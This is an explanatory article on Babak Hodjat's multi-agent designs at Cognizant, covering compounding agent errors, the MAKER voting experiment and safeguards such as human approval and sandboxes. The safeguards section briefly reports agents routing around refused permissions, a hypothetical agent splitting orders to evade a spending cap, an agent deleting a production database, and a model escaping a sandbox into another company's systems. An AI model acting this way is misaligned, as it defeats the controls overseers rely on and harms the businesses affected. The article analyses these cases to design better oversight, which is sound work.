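# Babak Hodjat on the risks of AI agents and how to limit them

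## Who is Babak Hodjat, and how do the agent systems Hodjat describes work?

Babak Hodjat is a computer scientist and the chief AI officer of Cognizant, an American IT services company with about 350,000 employees. He leads the company's AI research lab in San Francisco and promotes multi-agent systems as the way for businesses to use generative AI. In these systems, several AI programs called agents have separate roles and pass work to one another. He also warns that agents behave inconsistently and that their errors compound, and he holds that people must be accountable for what agents do. His enthusiasm and many of his warnings go back to research on cooperating software agents that he began at Kyushu University in Japan in 1997.

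### From Dejima to Cognizant

In Dropbox's podcast interview *Babak Hodjat on building smarter, more helpful AI*, Hodjat recalls that AI researchers in the late 1980s and 1990s could not build a system that coped with the whole world, so they built agents, which were programs that operated in a simplified one. Hodjat was studying what many of these "idiot savant" agents could do together. A friend took the word "agent" to mean an assistant that people could talk to. The friend had been in a bar in Japan where the owner, unable to find a tennis match with the remote control, turned to her son and said "Get me the tennis." Hodjat answered that natural language was far too hard, and the friend challenged him to try it with his agents.

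He did, and the technique became the basis of Dejima, a start-up that Hodjat founded with friends from Kyushu. Dejima worked on CALO, an office assistant project that the US defense research agency DARPA ran through the research institute SRI. In 2010, Apple bought Siri, a company that grew out of CALO.

Hodjat's contribution to Siri is less clear than the usual biographies suggest. His World Economic Forum biography calls Dejima's patented invention "the technology behind Apple's Siri". Hodjat told Dropbox that he was "not officially part of Siri", but that many Dejima engineers went to work on it and adopted the core technique. In Kyushu University's *Developer of the Natural Language Interface behind Apple’s Siri* (2024), he describes his system as the original Siri's language-understanding component. In *Secrets of Siri*, Weber, the Computer History Museum's curator, instead credits Adam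 Cheyer, Didier Guzzoni and others at SRI, along with a system called Active Ontologies, and doesn't mention Hodjat or Dejima. These accounts are compatible, since Siri could have drawn on several earlier systems, but the evidence for Dejima's contribution comes largely from Hodjat himself.

Hodjat then left language technology for a decade. In 2007 he, Cheyer and Antoine Blondeau founded the company that became Sentient Technologies, which used evolutionary algorithms (programs that generate many candidate strategies and keep the best) to trade stocks. After Sentient he went to Cognizant. Tech Brew (2024) reported that he was its chief technology officer for AI and ran a new lab that came out of the company's $1 billion pledge to generative AI. He has since become chief AI officer.

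By then he had returned to agents, for what he calls "completely the opposite" reason. In the 1990s, AI was too weak to deal with the world as a whole, so researchers used agents to limit what it had to handle. A modern language model can take on almost any role a user describes, such as an expert's or a hacker's, and behaves differently in each. A company that wants to use one for a particular task therefore has to confine it to that task, and Hodjat now sees agents partly as a way to do this.

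### What makes a model an agent

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text to produce language. Hodjat (2024), in *Getting started with AI agents (part 1)*, an article for the technology site VentureBeat, defines an agent as, at the least, an LLM that can call some tools. A tool is an ordinary program or service, such as a search engine, a database or a purchasing system. To use one, the LLM outputs a short structured request with the tool's name and the values to use. The surrounding software, not the LLM, carries out the request and adds the result to the LLM's input, as Cognizant's *Neuro SAN* (2025) explains for the company's own framework. The agent's role and limits are written in its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies each request to the LLM.

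Hodjat illustrates the difference with programming. An LLM without tools, given a coding task, writes some code and stops. The code may work if the task is simple, but on a harder task it may contain a mistake that goes undetected because nobody has run the program. An agent with the right tools writes the code, runs it in a container (a sealed-off environment where a faulty program can do little harm), receives the output or error message, changes the code and can run it again. The agent may use the same underlying LLM, but it has a better chance of producing useful code because it can base each attempt on the results of the last one.

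Tools also let an agent act outside the conversation. Hodjat's examples include an agent that processes tickets on a project board and one that issues alerts. An agent's mistake, such as a false alert, can take effect immediately, while a chatbot's wrong sentence has no effect until somebody acts on it.

In a multi-agent system, agents can use other agents as tools. Hodjat uses "down-chain" for the agents that a given agent can call and "up-chain" for those that call it. In Cognizant's *Agents as Tool* (2025), Daniel Fink, an engineer at the company, writes that each agent has a name, a plain-language description, instructions and, if needed, lists of parameters and tools. Each agent also has its own exchange with an LLM, so no single model has to process the whole task.

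### AAOSA, step by step

Hodjat's method for deciding which agent handles what is the Adaptive Agent-Oriented Software Architecture (AAOSA), the design that came out of the friend's challenge. In Cognizant's *AAOSA* (2026), he recounts its first use, a home entertainment system built in 1997 that took typed or spoken commands such as "Play the VCR and dim the lights." The top agent passed the command to an agent for each appliance, and the VCR agent passed it on to agents for Play, Stop, Rewind and so on. No component analyzed the whole sentence. The Play agent held a list of expressions such as "show" and "I want to see". An agent that found a match sent back a claim, a report that part of the command belonged to it. In a second pass, the agents with the strongest claims carried out their parts.

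The modern version keeps the two passes and replaces the word lists with LLMs. The whole protocol fits into a system prompt, which the VentureBeat article prints. With the explanation that Hodjat gives around it, an agent that receives an inquiry goes through these steps:

1. It calls its down-chain agents to find out which of them are responsible for all or part of the inquiry.
2. It asks the responsible ones what they need in order to handle their part.
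3. It checks whether other agents can supply those requirements. Anything still missing goes up-chain, and in the end to the human user.
4. It delegates each part of the inquiry, together with the information gathered, to the agent responsible.
5. It compiles the answers into one response and returns it up-chain.

Each down-chain agent does the same with its own down-chain agents. A call between agents contains only two pieces of text, the inquiry and a "mode". The mode marks the call as a question about responsibility, a question about requirements or a request for the answer.

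Hodjat's main example is a company intranet. In a large firm, each department's app has its own search box, so employees must find the right app and then type their question again. Hodjat would put an agent behind each app and another behind the main search box. Suppose an employee types "my significant other passed away" into the main box. The message contains no question and names no department. The main agent passes it to the department agents. The HR agent queries its benefits and payroll agents, and the legal agent queries a legal advice agent. Based on the replies, the HR and legal agents each claim part of the request.

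The benefits agent then responds that it can explain what the death means for health insurance and retirement plans, but needs to know which plans the employee has and whether the partner was a dependent. The payroll agent can help update tax deductions and arrange bereavement pay, and needs the company's leave policy and the current payroll setup to do so. The legal side offers general guidance. The main agent merges these responses into one reply with an HR part and a legal part.

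The example ends at the third step, before anyone has changed a tax deduction or booked leave. The employee would first have to provide the missing information, but not all of it. A bereaved person should hardly have to look up the company's leave policy, and under AAOSA's rules the HR agent would first look for another agent that has it. Whether such an agent exists depends on how well the designers mapped the organization beforehand. Hodjat advises starting that mapping from workflows and using the organizational chart as a weaker guide, because the same people deal with different colleagues in different processes.

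According to Cognizant's *Build Multi-Agent Systems In Minutes*, the agent network on the company's own intranet has more than 250 agents, serves 350,000 employees and has halved the number of support tickets. Cognizant published these figures on a page that promotes the product, and they measure use and workload, not how often the agents got something wrong.

### One responsibility each, and no loops

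The advice to keep agents small is as old as the architecture. *An Adaptive Agent Oriented Software Architecture*, a 1998 paper by Hodjat, Savoie and Amamiya, recommended that each agent "be kept simple in its responsibilities" and make few kinds of decision. The agents matched patterns, so words like "bigger" or "magnify" sent a request about a map to the magnification agent. Matching and learning were easier when an agent had fewer choices.

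An LLM does not need that help, and Hodjat grants in the 2026 Cognizant article that the fine division of the 1990s, with a separate agent for the rewind button, is no longer necessary. He now has other reasons for dividing work among agents. An agent can take only so much text into account at once and can handle only so many tools, so a single orchestrator that hands out all the work cannot manage the hundreds or thousands of agents that he expects companies to run. A firm can also replace an agent with one clear job, or buy it from another vendor, without rebuilding the other agents. Hodjat also wants to avoid concentrating responsibilities in one place, partly because a single agent can then have too many instructions to follow, which he calls overloading.

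AAOSA differs less from central control than it first appears to. Every agent orchestrates its own down-chain agents, and in the intranet example one agent still communicates with the employee and assembles the reply. But AAOSA distributes the decision about which agent is responsible for a message. The payroll agent determines whether a message concerns payroll, so the main agent doesn't need the details. In their 1998 paper, Hodjat and colleagues contrasted this with the Open Agent Architecture, which Cheyer had helped to develop and in which agents communicated through coordinating programs called facilitators. They conceded that a designer could build something like AAOSA with the Open Agent Architecture by treating each facilitator and its agents as a single agent and adding the ability to learn.

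Hodjat's other rule is that the network should be a directed acyclic graph, meaning that its links run one way and no path leads back to where it began. In his terms, no agent may be both down-chain and up-chain of another, whether directly or through intermediaries. Suppose that the HR agent can call payroll and payroll can call HR. When HR passes on an inquiry about bereavement pay, payroll follows the first step of the protocol and checks with its own down-chain agents, including HR, which then checks with payroll. Both are following their instructions, but the employee never gets an answer. Hodjat calls this a tailspin. In a network without loops, every call leads further down, so with *n* agents a chain of nested calls can involve at most *n* of them before it reaches one with no agents to call.

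Hodjat is right to say only that the rule "greatly reduces" the chance of a tailspin. The rule limits how deep a chain of calls can go, but one agent can still call the same down-chain agent any number of times, for instance because the answers keep falling short of what its instructions require.

The rule against loops is also a later addition. In the 1998 design, agents could send a request back to the input agents it had come from, and output agents or special "safeguard agents" were meant to catch endless cycles while the system ran. Cognizant's framework doesn't require the rule either. Fink lists "recursive graphs" among the arrangements it allows, so a company that wants a loop-free network has to design it that way.

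The agents of the 1990s ran on hard-coded rules, and Hodjat proved in his doctoral work that the approach was sound and correct. Today's agents use LLMs, and their protocol is a few English sentences in a prompt. An LLM will usually follow them, but nothing forces it to. Fink writes that a network's configuration file describes "what can call what, not what will call what". Hodjat's proof does not apply to these agents, and a company can find out whether they follow the protocol only by testing them.

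### Cognizant's interest

Cognizant's agent framework, Neuro San, is open source and free, and uses AAOSA by default. The company makes money from agents partly by selling the Multi-Agent Accelerator, a commercial product built on Neuro San that adds features and services for running agents at scale. Its bigger business is deploying AI inside other companies. *Cognizant Q3 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) reports that chief executive Ravi Kumar told investors in October 2026 that agentic AI was "the most significant enterprise opportunity since digitization". Kumar said Cognizant had more than 8,500 AI engagements and a group of over 18,000 employees devoted to Google's Gemini models.

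Two more such groups followed within two weeks. Cognizant organized more than 25,000 people around OpenAI's products, according to EconoTimes' *Cognizant Organizes OpenAI Delivery Group of More Than 25,000 Professionals* (2026). It then formed a group of similar size for Anthropic's Claude and added a service in which it runs Claude-based systems for clients, according to Rediff's *Cognizant Establishes Claude Frontier Capability Group To Scale AI Solutions* (2026).

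A company in this position gains when clients believe that agents are valuable and that they are difficult. Hodjat stressed the difficulty to Reuters in February 2026, when new tools from Anthropic and other start-ups had raised fears for the IT services industry. In *Threat to large IT firms 'overblown', Cognizant's AI chief says* (Suresh, 2026), he called the threat to large firms "overblown". He said that businesses were far from being able to rely on one all-purpose agent, and that most of Cognizant's clients still needed help to engineer, integrate and govern their systems, adding, "That mapping is our job." Cognizant's rivals Tata Consultancy Services and Wipro were also telling the market that AI would raise demand for their services.

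When Hodjat warns that agents need careful design and close watching, he is also describing something his employer sells. Kumar named "secure AI" as one of the company's four growth priorities and pointed to a platform called Neuro AI Trust. This commercial interest is a reason to check Hodjat's warnings against outside evidence, but a poor reason to dismiss them, because the core of his advice is much older than the product. The 1998 paper already included simple agents and safeguard agents. In a companion piece from the same year, *Adaptive Interaction Using the Adaptive Agent Oriented Software Architecture (AAOSA)*, Hodjat and Amamiya wrote that when the software fails, responsibility "lies fully with the designers".

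## How do agents' errors build up, and can dividing the work contain them?

Hodjat's list of failures starts with the LLM itself. In a second article for VentureBeat, he writes that LLMs confabulate (more commonly, "hallucinate"), producing false statements as fluently as true ones. They are also inconsistent, so the same agent can handle a request well once and badly the next time. He treats this inconsistency as a tradeoff for robustness. A conventional program does the same thing every time but fails on input its programmers did not foresee. An agent can usually handle such input, but less predictably. Hodjat therefore recommends testing parts of the network separately and, for critical agents, generating several outputs and choosing the least uncertain one.

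Other failures come from the way designers divide the work. Overloading happens because current LLMs don't always follow long, detailed instructions in full. A purchasing agent with forty rules may obey thirty-nine and skip the one that requires approval. Hodjat's remedy is granularization, which means splitting the agent into several connected ones, each with a short set of instructions. He expects this to make agents more consistent and tailspins rarer. Even a network without loops can fall into a tailspin, so he also wants a timeout. Software checks each query's message history, and if the history grows too long or repeats itself, the software stops and restarts the process, which frees the system but doesn't remove the cause of the tailspin.

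Agents also tend to pass everything they have received to the next agent, which can overload or confuse it. Hodjat would let each agent keep its own context and reset it when a new request begins, much as a website starts a new session. But every split creates another handoff that can fail. Chain of Thought's *Why do multi-agent systems fail, and how do you make them reliable?* (2026) places the main failures between agents, when a handoff loses necessary context or one agent accepts another's wrong output as true. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a compromise in which the system divides an overloaded request into an ordered list of subtasks. The original request stays available throughout, and each later subtask inherits the accumulated results but not the full log of how earlier agents reached them.

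The last design fault Hodjat lists is a coordinator that calls all the other agents to complete a task. He objects that it is a single point of failure and that its responsibilities become complicated, and he suggests a pipeline instead, in which each agent finishes its part and hands the work to the next. His complaint about complexity is stronger, because every agent in a pipeline is also a single point of failure. If ten agents in a row are each right 99% of the time, the final result is right about 90% of the time. But a coordinator does not have to be complicated. The one in *SCAD* (2026), a training method for agents on long tasks, has only two tools, one for handing out a subtask with a brief prompt and one for submitting the final answer.

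Hodjat's article gives no figures for how often these failures occur or how much granularization reduces them. His lab has since published an experiment with figures for divided work, though on a very different kind of task.

### Why long tasks fail

Hodjat warned in a Tahawultech.com interview, *Multi-Agent AI lay foundation for AGI-ready enterprises, says Cognizant CAIO*, that LLMs can make "catastrophic mistakes after only a couple of hundred reasoning steps" and that these mistakes compound in a company's workflows.

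Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one wrong step ruins the result. The chance that all *n* steps succeed is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is 37% for 100 steps and 13% for 200. At 99.9% per step, the chance for 200 steps rises to 82%, so a small improvement per step matters a great deal over a long task.

Calculations like this assume that errors are independent, that the error rate stays constant and that the agent never recovers, according to AI Engineer's account of a talk on agents. Real agents can do better or worse than these assumptions imply. A coding agent can recover by testing its program and fixing the fault, so that the mistake only delays it. In the experiments in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, however, accuracy per step fell as a task went on, partly because models make more mistakes when their earlier mistakes are in the context. Larger models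 could execute more steps, but size alone did not remove this effect. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) treats it as an open question whether agents on long tasks do better or worse than their performance on the separate stages would predict.

Hodjat does not give a source for "a couple of hundred", but the figure fits results on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves. Researchers at Apple gave the puzzle to reasoning models. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) summarizes their results, saying that models such as Claude 3.7 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves. The models had to write out the whole list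 of moves. A business agent that can look up an order's current state between steps has an easier task, so the figure is a poor guide to when it will fail.

### One move per agent

The lab responded with MAKER, a system that gives each move of the puzzle to a separate LLM call. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of MAKER on 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves. Hodjat is one of the paper's nine authors.

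Each prompt contains the rules, the positions of the disks, the previous move and the strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The LLM outputs the next move and the resulting positions, which go into the prompt for the following move. It never receives the history of the puzzle, so it has no earlier mistakes or irrelevant text to confuse it. The paper refers to these LLM calls as "microagents", although they use no tools and so hardly count as agents by Hodjat's own definition.

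Errors can still compound when the work is divided this way because, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, each of the million calls could fail. But the division makes every move cheap to check. MAKER sends the same prompt to the LLM several times, counting each output as a vote, until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. The software discards an output without counting it if it is longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process) or doesn't have the required format, since both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. The paper calls this red-flagging.

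One type of discarded output resembles a tailspin inside a single agent. At move 539,011, the LLM overlooked that the smallest disk was on top of another and concluded that three moves were legal, although it was stated in its instructions that there was only one. It repeatedly went over the same positions, at one point producing "Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think", until it reached the 2,048-token limit used for those early votes.

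The team first measured how often various models got a single move wrong, then calculated the lead each would need for a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* includes these estimates, all for models available in 2025:

| Model | Wrong moves per 1,000 | Lead needed (*k*) | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 36 | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.2 | 3 | $3,500 |
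| o3-mini | 1.8 | 3 | $9,400 |
| Kimi K2 | 39 | 6 | $22,900 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 357 | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 184 | 12 | $71,200 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,000 | none works | – |

The team chose GPT-4.1 mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one that hosted the cheaper gpt-oss-20B. Hodjat had written in VentureBeat that the LLM in an agent has to clear "a relatively high bar" and that smaller models may need a lot of extra work. MAKER lowers that bar by making each step tiny, but Llama still failed on every move.

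### How voting reduces errors

Suppose that there are only two candidate answers and that each vote is right with probability *p*. The right answer then wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

At 99% accuracy, the odds that a single vote is right are 99 to 1, and each additional vote in an answer's lead multiplies the odds that it is right by 99. A lead of three gives odds of 970,299 to 1, or about one wrong step in a million. A lead of four gives about 96 million to 1, or close to one wrong step in 100 million. Raising the required lead from three to four increases the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves in the puzzle right from about 34% to about 99%.

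For a task of *s* steps with one step per call, the chance of getting every step right is the expression above raised to the power *s*. The lead needed to keep that chance constant grows with the logarithm of *s*. At 99% accuracy, a task a thousand times longer needs a lead only one or two votes larger. The total cost is proportional to *s* ln *s*, so it rises a little faster than the number of steps.

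Giving each call more steps raises the cost steeply, because the whole sequence must be right to count as a correct vote. With *m* steps per call and the same lead, the cost is multiplied by roughly 1/*p*<sup>*m*−1</sup>. At 99% accuracy, that factor is 2.7 for 100 steps per call and about 23,000 for 1,000. This mathematical case for extreme division applies when the system checks work by repeating it and comparing the results. A system with another way to find the faulty step would avoid the added cost.

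GPT-4.1 mini got more than 99% of moves right, so a lead of three votes was enough. At its measured error rate, one attempt per move would have produced about 2,300 wrong moves, but with voting MAKER made none. It needed at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total, and settled the great majority of moves in the first few rounds.

### When votes go wrong together

The formula assumes that an error in one vote doesn't make an error in another more likely. The team first checked this by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and found no move that it got wrong both times. But each run would have contained only about 22 errors, and independent errors would have overlapped only 0.05 times on average. The check could rule out a model that always fails on the same moves, but it could easily miss a few moves that are especially difficult.

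Votes did sometimes share errors in the full run. When the team allowed long outputs and repaired faulty formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Red-flagging removed many of these cases but had little effect on the average error rate, so its main value was in catching shared errors.

Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, apparently because the LLM sometimes read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end. In the sample responses that Meyerson and colleagues print, it mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. One wrong response then put disk 13 at the start of the list, and another put it at the end. MAKER counts votes as equal only if both the move and the resulting positions match, so votes for the same illegal move were split between two candidates. The right answer won, helped by this chance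 split.

Several later papers explain why this weakness matters outside the puzzle. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) attributes shared errors to common training data, the wording of prompts and agents' influence on one another. MAKER's votes all came from one model with one prompt and little randomness. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) gives a formula by which three voters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only one and a half independent voters. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a hidden condition that makes all voters unreliable at once. If such a condition made the wrong answer the likely one on just one step in 10,000, a million-step task would contain about 100 such steps, and a longer vote would make the wrong answer even more likely to win them.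 When the right answer gets only 40% of votes on average, requiring a lead of three selects the wrong one 77% of the time.

### Work without a single right answer

Towers of Hanoi is unusually well suited to voting because every step has the same form and exactly one right answer, and software can check whether two answers match. The prompt included the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish "insights", such as finding a plan, from "execution", and say they tested execution. They also acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to measure how long LLMs could keep following instructions, and the puzzle is a sensible choice for that.

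Most office work lacks these features. In Hodjat's bereavement example, two good replies to the employee would differ in wording and perhaps in content, so exact matching would never produce a winner. The paper suggests that another LLM could judge whether answers are equivalent, but that LLM could also be wrong. Programming has the same problem, because many different programs can be correct. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that drawing five answers and voting raised the success rate on a set of Python problems by only 2.0 percentage points. Its own system judges candidate programs by running them.

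Dividing the work can also produce parts that are each correct but don't work together. Suppose one group of agents designs a customer database and another writes the billing program without learning how the first records addresses. Both groups may vote correctly on every question put to them, but the software still won't work, because more votes can't supply information that none of the voters has. In an online discussion of *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, one reader doubted that less rote tasks could always be divided into simple steps, and another replied that NASA manages large projects this way. The reply is fair, but people who divide large projects also have to make the parts fit together, and MAKER was not tested on that.

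In a second experiment, the lab took a small step toward tasks without a ready-made plan. Some agents divided a multiplication into smaller problems, others solved them, and further agents voted on the divisions and the answers. The system scored 100% on products of two five-digit numbers and about 95% on six-digit ones. However, each multiplication still has only one right answer. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) accepts MAKER's result but calls the system a "static, brute-force pipeline". It proposes learning how to divide each task, and its preliminary results show 40–70% fewer samples with no loss of correctness.

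Cognizant's publicity is less careful than the paper. *Shattering the Illusion* says that MAKER concerns "flawless execution of a known plan", but ends with the prospect of systems that "simply do not fail". In another article, Cognizant says that multi-agent designs let AI plan across long processes "without accumulating errors", although MAKER did no planning in the million-step run. Hodjat, too, told Tahawultech.com that MAKER had solved a "reasoning problem" that no single model had solved. The comparison is with models that had no tools, and an agent that could write and run code would have needed only the short program.

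### Ten thousand agents and a proof checker

By late 2026, teams of agents were completing tasks of far more than a couple of hundred steps without a strategy as simple as the one in MAKER's prompts. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) cites about 10,000 OpenAI agents that solved a longstanding mathematical problem. According to the VentureBeat report he links to, OpenAI could not rule out that a researcher's private data from Codex, its coding tool, had helped, so it is unclear how much of the solution the agents found on their own.

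A computer checked the proof using a proof checker, a conventional program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. If an agent submits a faulty step, the checker rejects it, and the agents can try again. The checker would reject the step even if ten thousand agents shared the misconception behind it, a protection that voting lacks. This stops errors inside the proof from compounding, but the checker cannot verify that the formal statement expresses what the mathematicians meant.

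This is stronger evidence for Hodjat's case for checking than for his case for many small agents. OpenAI did divide the work, but we can't tell from the result how much the division contributed and how much came from a stronger model. The result also didn't require a separate vote on every tiny step. Hodjat would be unlikely to welcome Davenport's argument that nobody can keep track of more than perhaps ten agents and that large swarms should be illegal.

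"A couple of hundred steps" is out of date as a general limit on what models can do. It was never very clear, since a step can be a disk move, a tool call or an hour of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, so a long run may be a sign of trouble. A better measure is the time a person would need for the same task. By that measure, the length of task that AI completes in half of its attempts has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

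A 50% success rate is too low for payroll, though. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, an agent that completes seven-hour tasks half the time reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about six minutes. Hodjat's warning about compounding errors therefore still applies where a company needs near-certainty and has nothing like a proof checker. One agent run in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* consisted of 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the run. Checking those two actions would have been more useful than voting on each of the other 96.

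## How would Hodjat limit what an agent can do on its own?

When an agent makes a purchase or sends a message to the wrong person, the action has effects outside the agent's own run that the company may not be able to reverse. In his second VentureBeat article, Hodjat describes six safeguards for agents that can take such actions. He advises designers to decide which safeguards each agent needs, because applying all six everywhere could be overkill. He illustrates only one of them, human approval, with a purchasing agent, but the example works for the other five too. Suppose the agent keeps a company stocked with printer toner. It checks the inventory, chooses a supplier and places the order through a purchasing tool.

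### A rule in the prompt or a rule in code

Hodjat's rule is that a person must confirm every purchase. The system prompt tells the agent to call a function named "check_with_human" and not to proceed "until it returns a value". Each order then has to wait until somebody answers the request. The rule also covers only the actions anticipated when it was written, so an agent could cancel the toner contract without breaking it. Taken literally, the wording would even let the agent proceed after a refusal, because "no" is also a value. An LLM would probably understand what Hodjat meant, but that is a weak basis for controlling a company's spending.

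For more critical uses, Hodjat wants "deterministic code external to the agent" to enforce the rule. A rule in the system prompt makes a forbidden request less likely but can't prevent it, because the LLM also processes the stock list and perhaps a supplier's web page, which could contain hidden instructions. External code is stronger because ordinary software, not the LLM, carries out the agent's request for an order. Before the order is sent, the code can check whether a manager has approved the supplier, quantity and price, and block the order if not. Nothing the LLM writes can get an unapproved order past that check, as long as the agent can't edit the approval record.

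Code can enforce a precise rule such as "nothing over $500" but is bad at enforcing a vague one such as "nothing suspicious". Even with the $500 limit, an agent that is refused a $600 order might split it into two $300 orders or email the supplier directly. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's permission requests, and the agent continued another way. To enforce the limit, the company would have to control every way the agent could reach the supplier and add up related orders.

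### A second agent and a measure of doubt

A safeguard agent can apply rules that are hard to write as code. The purchasing agent submits its proposed order and waits for approval. The safeguard agent might notice that the toner is for a printer the company no longer owns, or that the supplier's bank details have just changed. Each check requires at least one more LLM call, and the safeguard agent will block some good orders by mistake. The two agents can also make the same errors, as can happen with MAKER's votes, particularly if both use the same model and the same information. Hodjat doesn't specify which model the safeguard agent should use. He writes that designers can force an agent to consult it. This again requires code, because an agent may not follow a prompt.

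Hodjat's third safeguard measures how uncertain an LLM is about its output. He credits a technique from his lab, almost certainly the one in Qiu and Miikkulainen's *Semantic Density* (2024). An LLM can express one answer in many ways, so the method compares answers by meaning:

1. The LLM generates several different answers to the same question, and the software records how probable each one was.
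2. A smaller language model compares each of them with the answer under test. It estimates the chances that the two agree, contradict each other or have no bearing on each other.
3. Agreement scores 1, irrelevance ½ and contradiction 0. The semantic density is the average score, with more probable answers given more weight.

In symbols, with *w* for an answer's weight, *c* for the chance that it contradicts the tested answer and *n* for the chance that it is irrelevant:

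$$SD=\frac{\sum_i w_i\left(1-c_i-\tfrac{1}{2}n_i\right)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the purchasing agent answers that Supplier A holds the toner contract. Two sampled answers, with weights of 0.4 and 0.3, have the same meaning in different words. A third, with a weight of 0.2, gives only the contract's end date, and a fourth, with a weight of 0.1, names Supplier B. If the smaller model classifies all four comparisons with full confidence, the density is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.8.

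Qiu and Miikkulainen tested semantic density on seven open models of the time, including Llama 3, using four sets of questions. It beat six other methods in 26 of 28 comparisons. On the main measure, a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 68% to 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even in the best case, the wrong answer scored higher about 13% of the time. Four sampled answers were usually enough. The method needs the LLM's output probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

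According to *Inside Multi-Agent AI* (2025), an automated summary of a May 2025 podcast, Hodjat called the lab's work on uncertainty "a huge breakthrough". Researchers have since treated semantic density as one method among several. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares it with newer methods such as CoCoA, which combines an answer's probability with how consistent its meaning is across samples. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) uses it as a baseline, including on programming problems. Methods of this kind have difficulty with longer answers. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) calls for techniques suited to them after finding that newer models' answers averaged four to five words, up from 2.3 for an older model. The case for a purchase would be much longer. Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest splitting long answers into separate claims and scoring each.

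Hodjat proposes choosing the least uncertain output, but this method always selects one, even when every option is bad. To stop a doubtful purchase, the company needs a minimum score below which the agent must ask a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists Microsoft's Agent Framework as a product that supports this kind of escalation. But no minimum score will catch an error that the LLM makes consistently. If the price list is out of date, all the sampled answers will contain the old price and the density will be close to 1.

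### Stopping, handing over and rehearsing

The disengage button stops all autonomous agent processes at once. Somebody would press it after noticing strange orders, or when the company needs more consistency than agents can offer. Hodjat recommends that critical work then pass to a conventional program. For toner, the program could order ten cartridges from the usual supplier whenever stock falls below five. The company has to maintain this program even when it isn't in use, and the program can't restock toner if the usual supplier has closed.

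The button can't recall an order that has already gone out, and it only works if somebody notices the problem in time. Cognizant AI Lab's *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (2026) mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's production database in nine seconds, which led to thirty hours of downtime. Nine seconds is too short for anyone to notice the problem and press the button.

With work orders, the agent has no purchasing tool. It writes a suggested order, and a clerk places it. Hodjat recommends this mainly as a quick way to put agents to use before engineers have connected them to the company's apps. It is also the tightest limit of the six, because the agent can't buy anything, however badly it reasons. But the company gives up most of the speed it wanted from automation, and most of the protection is lost if the clerk copies every suggestion without reading it.

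It makes sense to test the system before release and again after any change to the model or the prompts. Hodjat would test parts of the network separately, use generative AI to write difficult test cases, and run the system in a sandbox before a small launch. Rare errors are hard to find this way. If the agent places 300 realistic test orders without a mistake, the company can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. At 10,000 orders a year, a 1% error rate would mean 100 bad orders.

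Sandboxes also need upkeep and can fail to contain a model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing for coding agents as "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. HFS Research's *Use Cognizant's open sandbox to cut risk of rogue agents* recounts how an OpenAI model got out of an isolated test environment through a configuration mistake and then reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face.

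### From approving to watching

Hodjat's description of the human role has changed. In *How to ensure the safety of modern AI agents and multi-agent systems* (January 2025), he wanted people to be "the ultimate arbiter and approver of higher-risk behaviour". This puts a human in the loop, since the agent can't go ahead without approval. In a later Tahawultech.com interview, *Multi-Agent AI lay foundation for AGI-ready enterprises, says Cognizant CAIO*, he expects agents to work as team members with "human-on-the-loop oversight", where a person watches and can step in. The interview is undated, but it mentions MAKER, which dates from late 2025, and it was online by May 2026.

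He still sees a role for human approval. In the same interview he says that people must stay involved "to take responsibility for consequential decisions". For example, a company could let an agent order toner under supervision but still have a manager approve a new printer fleet. But he doesn't say which decisions should need approval, and he now leaves more of the checking to software. He calls for logs of agents' decisions, for "agents monitoring agents" and for "controlled autonomy", in which teams build their own agents but connect them to a system that the company governs. According to the description of AI-Curious' February podcast *Deep-Dive Into Agentic Workflows, w/ Cognizant's Head of AI* (2026), he predicts that people will delegate more than they expect as systems become more trustworthy.

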